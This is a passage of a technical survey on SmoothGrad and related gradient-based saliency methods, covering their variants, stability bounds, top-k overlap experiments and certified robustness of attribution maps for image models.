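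The correct ranking depends on how much we change a feature. Raising the first feature by 0.01 increases the output by 0.010, while raising the second by the same amount increases it by 0.020. For an increase of 0.2, the output rises by 0.200 for the first feature and 0.182 for the second. The two effects are equal at a step of about 0.19. The raw gradient ranks the features correctly for smaller steps, and SmoothGrad with σ = 0.2 does so for a step equal to σ.

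The smoothed scores exaggerate the gap, though. They make the first feature look nearly four times as important as the second, whereas a random Gaussian step with σ = 0.2 typically moves the output by 0.20 through the first feature and 0.14 through the second. The second feature's smoothed score is too low because increasing that feature raises the output in some places and lowers it in others, so its gradients partly cancel in the average.

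The smoothed ranking is also much more stable. As x₂ moves away from 0, the second feature's raw score falls below 1 at x₂ ≈ 0.105, and the raw order flips. If we rank by absolute value, the order flips back at about 0.209 and keeps alternating along the ripple. The second feature's smoothed score never exceeds 0.27 in absolute value, so the smoothed order is the same for every x₂.

This order depends on the noise level. The second feature's smoothed score at x₂ = 0 stays above 1 until σ reaches about 0.12, so with σ = 0.1 SmoothGrad would give the same order as the raw gradient.

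The ranking also depends on the number of copies averaged. At σ = 0.2 the second feature's derivative has a standard deviation of about 1.39, so an average over 50 copies has a standard error of about 0.20. The gap between the two smoothed scores is 0.73, so 50 copies almost never give the wrong order, while 10 copies do about 5% of the time. If the gap were only 0.1, even 50 copies would give the wrong order in about 30% of runs. An error like this may change which features are in the top-k set even if it isn't visible in a picture.

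### Averaging squares, or taking the variance

The slopes in the example cancel because SmoothGrad keeps their signs while averaging. Two variants use the same noisy copies but combine the gradients differently. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each derivative before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance of the derivatives across the copies. The table shows the results at x₂ = 0 with σ = 0.2 and unlimited copies, including the result of taking absolute values before averaging.

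| How the gradients are combined | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient, no noise | 1 | 2 | x₂ |
| Mean (SmoothGrad) | 1 | 0.27 | x₁ |
| Mean of absolute values | 1 | 1.27 | x₂ |
| Mean of squares (SmoothGrad-Squared) | 1 | 2.00 | x₂ |
| Variance (VarGrad) | 0 | 1.93 | x₂ |

The mean measures the overall trend of the output as the feature rises. The mean of squares measures how steeply the output changes with the feature, whether up or down. The variance, which VarGrad uses, measures how much the slope changes from place to place. It gives the first feature zero because that feature's slope is 1 everywhere, although a large enough change in it can move the output further than any change in the second. VarGrad would give every feature in a linear credit model zero, so it could not rank them. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity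 to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced VarGrad as a "variance analog to SmoothGrad" but did not argue that variance measures importance.

The mean of squares is about 2.00 for every x₂, so SmoothGrad-Squared ranks these features as consistently as SmoothGrad does, but in the opposite order. We therefore can't choose between the two methods on stability alone.

On photographs, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad usually give similar maps. The mean of squares equals the variance plus the square of the mean, so the two nearly coincide when the average gradient is close to zero. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, found that this appears to hold for many images. (They also found that both variants did far better than plain SmoothGrad at picking out pixels that a retrained model misses.)

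SmoothGrad-Squared has two definitions. Hooker and colleagues use the average of the squares, while *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) defines it as the square of the average. In the example, the square of the average gives (1, 0.07), which is the same order as SmoothGrad's and the reverse of the order under Hooker and colleagues' definition.

Hooker and colleagues point out that the open-source code for SmoothGrad squares the gradients by default, although the 2017 paper never mentions squaring. The current saliency library from PAIR, a research group at Google, turns on an option named "magnitude" by default, with 15% noise and 25 copies. MONAI, a library for medical imaging, has the same defaults. In its code, the option adds up the squared gradients, takes the square root and divides by the number of copies. With 25 copies at σ = 0.2, this would give the two features about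 0.20 and 0.28. The second feature would rank first, the opposite of the order from the published formula. Anyone reporting a SmoothGrad ranking should therefore state whether the code squares the gradients.

### Does SmoothGrad smooth the gradient?

Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018) give a different account in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, concluding that SmoothGrad "does not make the gradient of the score function smooth". They expand the gradient at each noisy copy as a Taylor series around the original input and then average. The odd-order terms vanish because positive and negative noise are equally likely, which leaves the raw gradient plus a series of its second, fourth and higher even derivatives, multiplied by growing powers of σ. They find no smoothing term in this series.

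The formula is sound for smooth functions, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because the full series equals the blur. For the second feature at x₂ = 0 and σ = 0.2, the series 2 − 4 + 4 − 2.67 + 1.33 − … sums to 0.27, the same value as before. The result is smoother, though. The second feature's raw score can change by up to 20 per unit of x₂, and its smoothed score by up to 2.7.

Agarwal and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the gradient's length is at most L, the smoothed gradient changes at a rate of at most cL/σ, where c is a constant. They give c as 0.5, which is slightly too small. For f(x) = |x|, L = 1 and the rate at x = 0 is about 0.8/σ. The correct constant in general is also about 0.8.

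The series is also a poor guide to many real networks. A network built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, is made of flat pieces joined at sharp edges. Inside each piece the gradient is constant, so all higher derivatives are zero. In the simplest case, the function |x|, the gradient at x = 0.1 is 1 and the series adds nothing to it. Yet the average gradient with σ = 0.2 is only 0.38, because many of the noisy copies fall below zero, where the gradient is -1. The remainder term of the formula contains the whole difference. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that most networks are only piecewise differentiable, but hope that the series still applies because smooth functions can approximate them. They also say that computing the series directly is intractable, so they did not test it numerically.

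Their second result is that VarGrad does not depend on the gradient at the input. This is right in the sense that adding a linear function to the model shifts every gradient by the same amount, which leaves the variance unchanged. This is the general reason VarGrad gave the first feature zero.

### Noise on the model's weights

Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2021), in *NoiseGrad*, suggest another reason why SmoothGrad's maps look better. They observed that noise of 10–20% significantly lowers a classifier's accuracy, so some noisy copies must cross the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. They think SmoothGrad works partly by collecting gradients from the steep region around this boundary. The drop in accuracy doesn't show that crossing the boundary improves the maps. Comparing averages with and without the copies that change class would test this more directly.

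If the decision boundary matters, one could move it instead of the input. NoiseGrad does this by multiplying every weight in the network by its own random factor, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean 1. It computes a gradient map for each altered network and averages the maps. FusionGrad adds noise to both the weights and the input and averages over all the combinations, so ten altered networks and ten noisy inputs require 100 gradient maps.

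They aim for a level of weight noise that removes about 5% of the model's accuracy advantage over chance. A ten-class model with 90% accuracy, where chance is 10%, would fall to 86%. For FusionGrad, they suggest halving both noise levels.

Adding noise to a model's weights can leave a ranking unchanged where adding noise to the input would reverse it. The raw gradient describes one model at one input, while NoiseGrad averages the gradient over similar models and SmoothGrad averages it over similar inputs. If the numbers 1, 0.2 and 10 in the sine example are the model's weights, NoiseGrad multiplies them by random factors, which change the ripple's height and frequency. The ripple is still steep at x₂ = 0 in nearly every altered model, and the average gradient is still (1, 2), so NoiseGrad ranks the second feature first. FusionGrad with both noise levels at 0.1 gives about (1, 1.20), which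 keeps the same order because the halved input noise blurs the ripple too little to reverse the ranking.

Bykov and colleagues tested the methods on handwritten digits pasted onto unrelated photographs. The background carries no information about the digit, so a good ranking should put its top pixels in the box around the digit. The box covers a quarter of the image, so a random ranking would put about 25% of its top pixels there. The table gives averages over 256 images.

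| Method | Top pixels inside the box | Faithfulness correlation | Change under small input shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 73% | 0.341 | 0.076 |
| SmoothGrad | 83% | 0.347 | 0.059 |
| NoiseGrad | 83% | 0.364 | 0.022 |
| FusionGrad | 84% | 0.370 | 0.015 |

The faithfulness column shows the correlation between the total score of a random set of 32 pixels and the fall in the model's output when those pixels turn black. By this measure, SmoothGrad barely improves on the raw gradient, and even FusionGrad's lead is small compared with the variation between images (standard deviation about 0.15). The gains in the first column are clearer and suggest that both kinds of noise move irrelevant background pixels down the ranking, though one dataset with small images is limited evidence.

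The last column shows the largest differences, but it measures how far the scores move, not whether their order changes. Averaging gradients that partly cancel shrinks the scores, as in the sine example. Unless one rescales the maps first, smaller scores lower this measure even if the ranking is no steadier.

NoiseGrad also takes more compute, since a network usually has many more weights than an image has pixels, but both methods remain standard comparisons. Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, keep the sampling and averaging of SmoothGrad and FusionGrad but replace the gradient with a signal that softens the on-off behaviour of ReLU units. They do this partly because, when a unit's input varies randomly near zero, its average on-off state changes gradually with that input. The softening imitates part of the effect of input noise without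 using noisy copies.

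## How much steadier do rankings become?

In the sine example, input noise kept the order of two features fixed as the input moved. Ye and Farnia looked for a similar effect in image networks when the training data changes. They proved a bound on how much a SmoothGrad map can depend on a single training example and counted how many top pixels two separately trained networks share.

### The stability bound

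Ye and Farnia consider two networks whose training sets differ in one example, and compute both networks' maps for the same input. They measure how far each map lies from a reference map, the average map over all training sets of that size. Their stability error is the expected difference between these two distances, for the worst choice of training sets and input. This error can't exceed the expected distance between the two maps, so it roughly measures how far a map moves when one training example is replaced.

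Let U be their upper bound on this error for the raw gradient. For SmoothGrad the upper bound is

U × (a/σ)^(1/(βc + 1)).

The constant a depends on the network's depth and on limits on the size of its weights. The constant β limits how quickly the slope of the training loss can change as the weights change, and the step size at training step t is at most c/t.

The paper's introduction describes an improvement by a factor of 1/σ, which would halve the bound whenever σ doubles. The theorem gives a weaker improvement, because the exponent on 1/σ approaches 1 only as βc approaches zero. Doubling σ lowers the bound by 29% when βc = 1 and by 7% when βc = 9. In deep networks βc could be much larger. For a five-layer network with the limits on weights and inputs all set to 1, β can be as high as 400 under the paper's formula. Even with c = 0.1, doubling σ would then lower the bound by less than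 2%.

Also, the bound is lower than U only if σ is larger than a, which is 0.25 in the five-layer example. For a smaller σ, the bound is higher than U, and it grows without limit as σ approaches zero, even though SmoothGrad then becomes the raw gradient. Ye and Farnia describe the factor as smaller than 1 without stating this condition.

A falling upper bound does not prove that the error falls. The raw gradient's true error may be far below U, and the theorem does not rule out a SmoothGrad error as large as the raw gradient's. The theorem gives a reason to expect steadier maps, but the evidence for them comes from the experiments.

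### Top pixels shared by two networks

Training a new network for every replaced example would take too long, so Ye and Farnia replaced all the examples at once. They trained one ResNet50 on each of two disjoint sets of 500,000 ImageNet images and compared the two networks' maps for 512 test images. They also compared ready-made networks: two ResNet50s trained with different recipes, and pairs with different architectures, including the transformer Swin-T and the convolutional network ConvNeXt-T. They made the smoothed maps with a noise level of 15% and 100 noisy copies.

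The table gives the IoU of the top 500 pixels and the structural similarity, each before and after smoothing. Structural similarity compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two pictures in small windows, and equals 1 for identical pictures. The shared-pixel counts are converted from the average IoU, and this conversion slightly overstates the true average count.

| Networks compared | Method | IoU | Shared pixels of 500 | Structural similarity |
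|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different training data | Raw gradient | 0.061 → 0.122 | 57 → 109 | 0.163 → 0.227 |
| | Integrated Gradients | 0.085 → 0.163 | 78 → 140 | 0.270 → 0.326 |
| | Grad-CAM | 0.110 → 0.158 | 99 → 136 | 0.872 → 0.846 |
| | Grad-CAM++ | 0.127 → 0.221 | 113 → 181 | 0.874 → 0.886 |
| Different recipes | Raw gradient | 0.050 → 0.092 | 48 → 84 | 0.150 → 0.179 |
| | Integrated Gradients | 0.072 → 0.141 | 67 → 124 | 0.259 → 0.294 |
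| | Grad-CAM | 0.070 → 0.165 | 65 → 142 | 0.729 → 0.754 |
| | Grad-CAM++ | 0.047 → 0.174 | 45 → 148 | 0.725 → 0.743 |
| ResNet34 and ResNet50 | Raw gradient | 0.053 → 0.112 | 50 → 101 | 0.141 → 0.180 |
| | Integrated Gradients | 0.064 → 0.150 | 60 → 130 | 0.249 → 0.279 |
| ResNet50 and Swin-T | Raw gradient | 0.025 → 0.068 | 24 → 64 | 0.095 → 0.140 |
| | Integrated Gradients | 0.031 → 0.088 | 30 → 81 | 0.172 → 0.202 |
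| ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-T | Raw gradient | 0.035 → 0.079 | 34 → 73 | 0.102 → 0.167 |
| | Integrated Gradients | 0.041 → 0.109 | 39 → 98 | 0.208 → 0.258 |
| Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T | Raw gradient | 0.047 → 0.100 | 45 → 91 | 0.201 → 0.201 |
| | Integrated Gradients | 0.053 → 0.121 | 50 → 108 | 0.268 → 0.242 |

Smoothing raised the IoU in all 16 comparisons and usually about doubled it. Two sets of 500 pixels picked at random from a 224 by 224 image would share about 5, so even the unsmoothed maps agree far more than chance would predict. But for the raw gradient, the two networks trained on different data still disagree about 391 of the top 500 pixels after smoothing, so most of the top pixels in a SmoothGrad map would not rank there after a second training run.

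The comparison with chance also makes the overlap look somewhat more impressive than it is. If every map put its top pixels in the central quarter of the image, where photographers tend to place the subject, two otherwise random sets would share about 20 pixels. Comparing maps of two unrelated photographs would show how much of the overlap comes from such tendencies, but the table has no such baseline.

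Structural similarity fell in two comparisons and stayed level in one. For Grad-CAM with different training data, Ye and Farnia explain that smoothing occasionally changed one network's map a lot and the other's very little. In the Grad-CAM rows, a structural similarity of 0.872 went with an IoU of only 0.110, so two maps can score high on structural similarity and still share few of their top-ranked pixels. Grad-CAM's map for a ResNet50 starts as a 7 by 7 grid, so each cell covers 1,024 pixels, and the top 500 pixels can fit inside half a cell. The IoU therefore depends largely on whether both networks' maps peak in the same cell.

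Methods that were already smooth may improve less. Ye and Farnia also tested MoreauGrad, which has a different kind of smoothing built in, and its IoU rose by about a third, from 0.118 to 0.156.

The gradient rows may come from averaging squared gradients instead of signed ones. The paper's formula averages signed gradients, but the maps came from PAIR's saliency library, which squares the gradients by default, and the paper doesn't state which setting it used. If the default was on, the doubling for the raw gradient came from averaging squares, not from SmoothGrad as Smilkov and colleagues published it.

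It is also unclear how much agreement we should want. Two networks can be equally accurate and still rely on different parts of the image. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compares models that perform almost equally well, and treats low top-k overlap as evidence that they decide on different grounds. On that reading, some of the disagreement in the table reflects real differences between the models, especially between a transformer and a convolutional network, and a method that removed all of it would hide those differences. We can't tell from the overlap figures whether smoothing has removed meaningless variation or a real difference between two models.

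### Steadier rankings or smaller numbers?

Ye and Farnia also measured the Euclidean distance between the two networks' maps, on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a set of small images. It fell consistently as σ rose. This is weaker evidence than the overlap, because the distance depends on the size of the scores. Suppose one network gives three pixels the scores (3, 2, 1) and another gives them (2, 3, 1). The distance between the maps is 1.41. Dividing every score by ten reduces it to 0.14, but the top-ranked pixel still differs between the two maps.

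SmoothGrad shrinks scores, as the sine example showed, and for large σ this follows from the theorem's assumptions. Ye and Farnia rescale the noisy inputs so that the class score stays within some limit F, and the length of the averaged gradient is then at most F/σ. Any two SmoothGrad maps are therefore at most 2F/σ apart, even if they come from unrelated networks. This distance goes to zero as σ grows, whether or not the ranking becomes steadier.

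Dividing each map by its length before comparing would remove this effect, but the paper doesn't mention doing this in its main text or appendix. We therefore can't tell how much of the fall in distance is due to shrinkage. The IoU depends only on the order of the scores, so shrinkage doesn't affect it, and the doubling in the table is a real change in the rankings.

The two kinds of measure also seem to disagree at high noise. The distance between maps kept falling as σ grew, but Ye and Farnia report that structural similarity and IoU were best at a "proper choice" of σ. This implies that beyond some noise level the maps keep getting closer while their rankings agree less.

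Stability can also be tested by keeping the model fixed and changing the input. In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) made 50 small random changes to each of 100 ImageNet photographs and recorded the largest change in the map. (A deliberately chosen change could change the map more.) They compared SmoothGrad, using 10% noise and 50 copies, with Integrated Gradients on six networks. SmoothGrad's maps moved between 5 and 17 times less in absolute distance.

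They also computed a relative measure, which divides the proportional change in the map by the proportional change in the input. SmoothGrad lost most of its advantage on this measure. It was about level with Integrated Gradients on three networks, better on two, and more than three times worse on ResNet101, at 102 against 30. Some of SmoothGrad's relative change may be sampling error, since 50 fresh draws give a slightly different map even for an unchanged photograph. Integrated Gradients also multiplies its scores by the difference between the input and the reference input, so the absolute distances for the two methods aren't really in the same units. SmoothGrad's lead of 5 to 17 times therefore doesn't show that its rankings are more stable.

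*Playing the network backward* (2026) compares SmoothGrad more directly with the raw gradient. With 15% noise and 50 copies, SmoothGrad lowered the maximum sensitivity to input changes from 1.448 to 0.735 and the average from 1.072 to 0.600. With 10% noise the figures were 0.726 and 0.586, so raising the noise to 15% brought no gain. These figures again measure distances between maps, not how many features change rank.

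### Changes that leave the prediction alone

The Feature Attribution Stability Suite of Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar keeps only pairs of images with the same predicted class. It checks only the top class, so it keeps a pair even if the model's confidence falls sharply. Its five changes to the images are fairly large and include a rotation by 15 degrees, a shift by 20 pixels and a 50% increase in brightness.

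The suite does not include SmoothGrad, but it shows how much a method's rating depends on the measure. The table gives the ImageNet results, with rank correlations converted back to the usual scale, where 0 means no relation. GradientSHAP approximates Shapley values using gradients at random points between a reference input and the actual input. LIME switches patches of neighbouring pixels on and off and fits a linear model to the outputs.

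| Method | Structural similarity | Rank correlation | IoU of top 100 values | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.885 | 0.93 | 0.314 | 0.722 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.706 | 0.21 | 0.060 | 0.457 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.681 | 0.14 | 0.037 | 0.429 |
| LIME | 0.342 | 0.16 | 0.072 | 0.332 |

LIME comes last overall but second by IoU, as it does on the other two datasets, CIFAR-10 and COCO. Its IoU is hard to interpret because LIME gives every pixel in a patch the same score. With about 100 patches per image, a typical patch contains some 1,500 of the 150,528 values, so the top 100 are usually an arbitrary selection from one patch, determined by how the software breaks ties.

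The IoUs here are not comparable with those of Ye and Farnia, who kept the top 1% of pixels, while the suite keeps the top 0.07% of values. How many pairs the rule about predictions removed is also unclear. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar report that 63.3% of ImageNet pairs kept their class on average, but the highest rates they list for the five changes, over all models and datasets, average only about 41%, so the two breakdowns can't both be right.

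The rule is sound, and it also matters for retrained networks. The 512 photographs in the overlap experiment were a random sample, so the two networks presumably disagreed about the class of some of them. Reporting the overlap separately for photographs on which the networks agreed would show whether the disagreements lower the average overlap.

### Near misses

Top-k overlap counts a pixel as lost even if the highlight has moved by only one pixel. In *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2024) argue that this makes harmless shifts look like failures. They propose counting a top pixel as matched if the other map has a top pixel anywhere in a small window around it.

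They tested this on a ResNet50 with ImageNet photographs whose pixel values they had randomly raised or lowered. With a window of 7 by 7 pixels, the overlap rose from 0.38 to 0.79 for the raw gradient and from 0.26 to 0.71 for Integrated Gradients. By this measure, most of the pixels that seemed to drop out of the top set had a replacement nearby.

But a wide window produces many matches by chance. Two sets of 1,000 pixels scattered at random over a 224 by 224 image share about 2% of their pixels, while about 63% of the pixels in one set have a pixel from the other within the 7 by 7 window. The top pixels of a raw gradient map are usually quite scattered, so 0.79 is much less impressive than it looks. A 3 by 3 window would be a better test, since only about 17% of the pixels in random sets would match.

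Kamath and colleagues also asked people to compare maps from before and after a change to the image. They counted 70% of the answers as agreeing with their measure and 30% as agreeing with plain overlap. But the first category is very broad, since it includes people who saw no difference between the maps, people who saw a difference but found both maps relevant to the image, and people who preferred the map of the altered image.

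The criticism is right for photographs, and the 109 shared pixels may understate how similar two SmoothGrad maps are. Nobody seems to have measured whether smoothing still helps when nearby pixels count as matches. It might help less, because this would also increase the overlap between raw gradient maps. In a loan application, neighboring columns shouldn't count as matches, because the column next to "annual income" is a different feature and swapping the two changes the explanation.

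### The constant map

Myana and colleagues propose a method that, like Integrated Gradients, follows a line from a reference input to the actual one, but at each step divides the change in the model's output according to weights. A temperature setting controls how equal the weights are. On ResNet101, its maps changed about 8,000 times less than those of Integrated Gradients in absolute distance, and 28 times less on the relative measure.

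Even the relative measure makes a map like this look steadier than its ranking is. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the ranking, but it makes the map longer as a vector, so any given change is a smaller fraction of its length. When Myana and colleagues raised the temperature, the maps became steadier and then levelled off, while the results for faithfulness and for how well the maps located the object were best at a middle temperature and then got worse.

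At a high enough temperature, every pixel gets the same score. If the software breaks ties by position, the top 500 pixels are the first two rows of the image and part of the third. These pixels are the same for every photograph and every network, so the IoU is exactly 1.

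## How much of a top-k set can be guaranteed?

Experiments like these test only a limited number of changes to each image, and an untested change could still reorder the map. A certificate is a proof that covers every change up to a given size. For one image, it guarantees that at least i of the top k features stay in the top-k set. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (Levine, Singla and Feizi, 2019) gave the first such certificate.

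The proof depends on adding noise to the input, so it applies to the smoothed map but not the raw one. It also does not show whether the top features are the ones the model relies on.

### From noisy copies to a proof

Suppose we make many noisy copies of an image and count how often each pixel lands in the top-k set. This gives the pixel's selection probability under input noise. If the image changes slightly, its noisy copies still spread over almost the same region, so the selection probability can't change much, however irregular the network is.

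Levine and colleagues measure the change by its Euclidean length ρ over all the pixel values. At most, it can lower a selection probability of p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ρ/σ) or raise it to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ρ/σ), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, ρ = 0.03 and σ = 0.1, a selection probability of 90% can fall no lower than about 84%, and one of 75% can rise no higher than about 84%. So after any such change, a pixel that was in the top-k set in 90% of noisy copies is certain to outrank any pixel that was there in at most about 75%.

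For the whole set, let h_[i] be the i-th highest value in the smoothed map. At least i of the top k features survive if

Φ(Φ⁻¹(h_[i]) − 2ρ/σ) ≥ h_[2k−i].

The factor of 2 allows for one feature's value falling while the other's rises. To see where 2k − i comes from, take k = 5 and i = 4, so that the condition compares the fourth value with the sixth. Suppose the condition holds but only three of the original top five features survive. Then two newcomers entered from sixth place or below, so at least one of them was seventh or lower. The original top four still outrank that newcomer, and since it is now in the top five, those four must be too. This contradicts the assumption that only three survived.

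For example, if the six highest values are 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.65 and 0.56, the condition holds for i = 4, because no value of 0.75 or less can overtake 0.90. This guarantees a top-5 overlap of at least 0.8.

The same argument works if we compare the fourth value with the seventh, so the published condition is slightly stricter than necessary. For i = k, the published condition compares the k-th value with itself, so it can certify that the whole set survives only if all k features are in the set in every noisy copy.

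The guarantee also covers only very small changes. A total length of 0.03 across the whole image is enough to move 58 of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour photograph by one intensity level each. The random shifts of 8 levels that Ghorbani and colleagues applied to every pixel have a length of about 12, which is about 400 times as long.

### Sampling error

The condition assumes unlimited noisy copies. With q copies of an image that has n values, Levine and colleagues allow a margin of √(ln(40n)/(2q)) on each estimate. This margin holds for all n estimates at once with 95% confidence. They subtract it from the higher estimate and add it to the lower one.

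With SmoothGrad's usual 50 copies, the margin is 0.395, which is too large to guarantee any ranking. For the same ρ and σ as before, even a pixel that made the top-k set in all 50 copies could not be certified to outrank one that never did. Levine and colleagues therefore used 8,192 copies, which cuts the margin to 0.031. The pixel at 90% can then be certified to outrank pixels measured at up to about 67%, compared with 75% if there were no margin.

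This is partly because the margin is the same for every pixel. An exact binomial calculation would narrow it to about 0.27 for pixels that are in the set in all 50 copies or in none. That would separate these two groups from each other, but little else.

The certificate compares the map computed from 8,192 copies of the original image with the exact smoothed map of the changed image. If the second map is also computed from a finite number of copies, it has sampling error that the certificate does not include.

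### Sparsified SmoothGrad

The condition applies to any scores between 0 and 1, so Levine and colleagues first tried it on ordinary gradient maps. They took absolute values, scaled each map so that its largest score was 1, and averaged the maps. Even with 8,192 copies, they could guarantee almost none of the top-k set. For squared gradients, the best guarantee covered 0.023% of the set, or about 7 of some 30,000 values.

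The scaling causes much of this, because a few extreme pixels set the scale and push the rest towards zero. With ρ = 0.03 and σ = 0.1, a pixel needs an average score of about 0.13 before the condition can place it above a pixel with a score of zero. If two pixels average 0.05 and 0.02, no certificate can separate them, however consistently the first outranks the second.

Sparsified SmoothGrad avoids this problem by averaging top-k membership. In each noisy copy, it gives a 1 to the highest-scoring pixels, for instance the top 10%, and a 0 to the rest. A pixel's average across the copies is its selection probability. A pixel that is always selected gets a value near 1 even if its gradient is a hundredth of the largest, so the gaps between values are wide enough to certify.

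A variant that sets the lowest scores to 0 but leaves the rest graded supports this explanation. Without a cap on the highest scores, it guaranteed almost nothing. Capping the top 1% made its guarantees almost as good as those of Sparsified SmoothGrad.

A ranking can still be stable when its certificate is empty. The average of squared gradients had certificates close to zero on ImageNet, but when Levine and colleagues attacked the maps of CIFAR-10 images, it held up about as well as the capped variant, which held up better than SmoothGrad.

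Selection probabilities also give a guarantee for a single pixel. Suppose each noisy copy selects 1,000 pixels, and one pixel is selected at least half the time. With unlimited copies and the same ρ and σ, that pixel is guaranteed to outrank every pixel with a selection probability below 27%. The selection probabilities add up to 1,000, so at most about 3,650 pixels can reach 27%. The pixel therefore stays within about the top 3,650, a much weaker guarantee than staying in the top 1,000.

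### Voting by rank

Sparsified SmoothGrad treats a pixel just above its cutoff the same as the highest-ranked one. Rényi-Robust-Smooth, a method by Liu and colleagues, instead ranks all the pixels for each noisy copy and gives them points that decline gradually with rank. The final map shows each pixel's average points.

Their proof borrows from Rényi differential privacy, a theory that limits how much a random output reveals about the input behind it. It uses the Rényi divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. For Gaussian noise, the argument runs as follows:

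1. If two images are a Euclidean distance L apart, the divergence between their noisy copies is αL²/(2σ²), where α is a parameter of the measure.
2. Computing gradients, ranking the pixels and awarding points cannot increase it.
3. Pushing the top-k overlap below a chosen level β requires some minimum divergence between the two final maps. The cheapest way is to even out the scores of the lowest members of the set and the highest non-members.
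4. If the divergence in step 1 is below this minimum, the overlap must be at least β.

Liu and colleagues tested both methods on photographs from VOC2007, a dataset with boxes around the objects. They used 50 noisy copies of each photograph and an attack that shifted each pixel by up to 8 intensity levels. Rényi-Robust-Smooth had about 10% more top-k overlap than Sparsified SmoothGrad. Its lead was larger with fewer copies, and with 15 the overlap was 60.8% against 47.7%. This is probably because Sparsified SmoothGrad counts how many copies have a pixel in their top set, so 15 copies allow only 16 different scores, and the many tied pixels have to be ordered at random. The attack targeted the raw gradient's top pixels, and one designed against the smoothed maps might reduce the overlap further for both methods.

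They also report guaranteed overlaps for shifts that affect every pixel at once. The guaranteed overlap falls from 67% for a shift of 0.02 to 27% for a shift of 0.04, while the measured overlap falls only from 67% to 63%. The proof for this case has a gap because it calculates the divergence for a single shifted value and applies it to the whole image. The divergences of independently noisy pixels add up, so the total is far larger when every pixel shifts, and these guarantees are unsafe to rely on. The gap does not affect the measured gain or the proof for Gaussian noise and Euclidean distance.

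Rényi-Robust-Smooth also put more of its top pixels inside the boxes than Sparsified SmoothGrad did, even when Sparsified SmoothGrad used the summed gradients to break ties. Liu and colleagues call this accuracy, but it measures agreement with a human annotator rather than faithfulness to the model.

### Attention maps and denoising

Heavy noise strengthens a certificate but obscures the images given to the model. In *Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) try to avoid this trade-off with denoised diffusion smoothing. The method adds Gaussian noise to the image, then removes it with a diffusion model, a network trained to recover clean images from noisy ones. The denoised image goes into a vision transformer, which divides it into patches and gives each an attention weight. Averaging these weights over many repetitions gives the smoothed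 attention map.

Hu and colleagues call a transformer "faithful" if, for every image within a distance R of the original, the top-k overlap of the attention weights is at least β and the predicted class probabilities change by at most γ. This defines stability rather than faithfulness. Kurek, Trejter and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, who tried to reproduce the work, raise a similar objection and would call such a model robust instead.

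They examined two theorems and could not verify either as stated. According to the first, the predicted class cannot change if γ does not exceed a given limit, but they found a counterexample. A minor repair is to require γ to be strictly below the limit, because the two leading classes can tie at the limit.

The second theorem, which specifies how much noise makes a transformer "faithful", has more serious problems. Its proof relies on a notion of "utility robustness" that the paper never defines. The proof also uses the smallest divergence that keeps the top-k set intact, when it should use the smallest one that breaks it. Kurek and colleagues replaced this step with the result from Liu and colleagues, but their revised theorem still has a slip. It gives an upper limit on σ where the argument requires a lower one, because there is no guarantee with too little noise.

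The experiments are more convincing. Kurek and colleagues attacked ImageNet photographs and measured how well the maps matched human outlines of the objects. The table gives the average IoU between map and outline for two transformers, without and with denoised diffusion smoothing. The methods combine attention weights, gradients or relevance scores in different ways.

| Method | ViT | DeiT |
|---|---|---|
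| Raw attention | 0.43 → 0.46 | 0.44 → 0.38 |
| Rollout | 0.52 → 0.58 | 0.48 → 0.47 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.42 → 0.47 | 0.39 → 0.47 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.40 → 0.41 | 0.37 → 0.36 |
| Transformer Attribution | 0.52 → 0.58 | 0.46 → 0.60 |
| Attribution Rollout | 0.53 → 0.60 | 0.45 → 0.61 |

Smoothing helped in nine of the twelve cases. For Transformer Attribution on ViT, the original paper reported a rise from 0.62 to 0.65; the reproduction found a larger gain but lower scores. Other baselines differed more from the original. Grad-CAM, for example, reached 0.42 in the reproduction, against 0.58 in the original. Kurek and colleagues suspect that methods without gradients benefit less from smoothing, but Rollout uses no gradients and gained as much on ViT as Transformer Attribution did.

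The reproducers had only an outdated version of the code and did not attempt the experiments on the COCO and Cityscapes datasets. Smoothing increased the running time more than tenfold in some cases, even with just two noisy copies per image. Hu and colleagues mention 100,000 copies per image as an example. Two copies are far too few for a certificate, and none of the reproduced measures is the top-k overlap that the theorem is about. The reproduction therefore supports denoising as a practical defence but does not test the guarantee.

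### Certificates for individual pixels

A guarantee that 80% of the top-k set survives doesn't identify which features survive. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify each pixel separately. They compute an attribution map for each of 100 noisy copies of the image and mark the top K% of pixels in each map. They certify a pixel as important if they can conclude with enough confidence that its probability of being in the top K% is above 75%, and as unimportant if they can conclude the same about its probability of being outside the top K%. Otherwise they abstain.

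With σ = 0.15, a change of length 0.10 cannot lower a probability of 75% below 50%, so the majority vote gives a certified pixel the same label for every image within that distance. A stricter threshold would cover larger changes but needs more copies. At a threshold of 95%, the share of certified pixels fell to zero for every method, because even selection in all 100 copies isn't enough to establish a probability above 95% at the required confidence.

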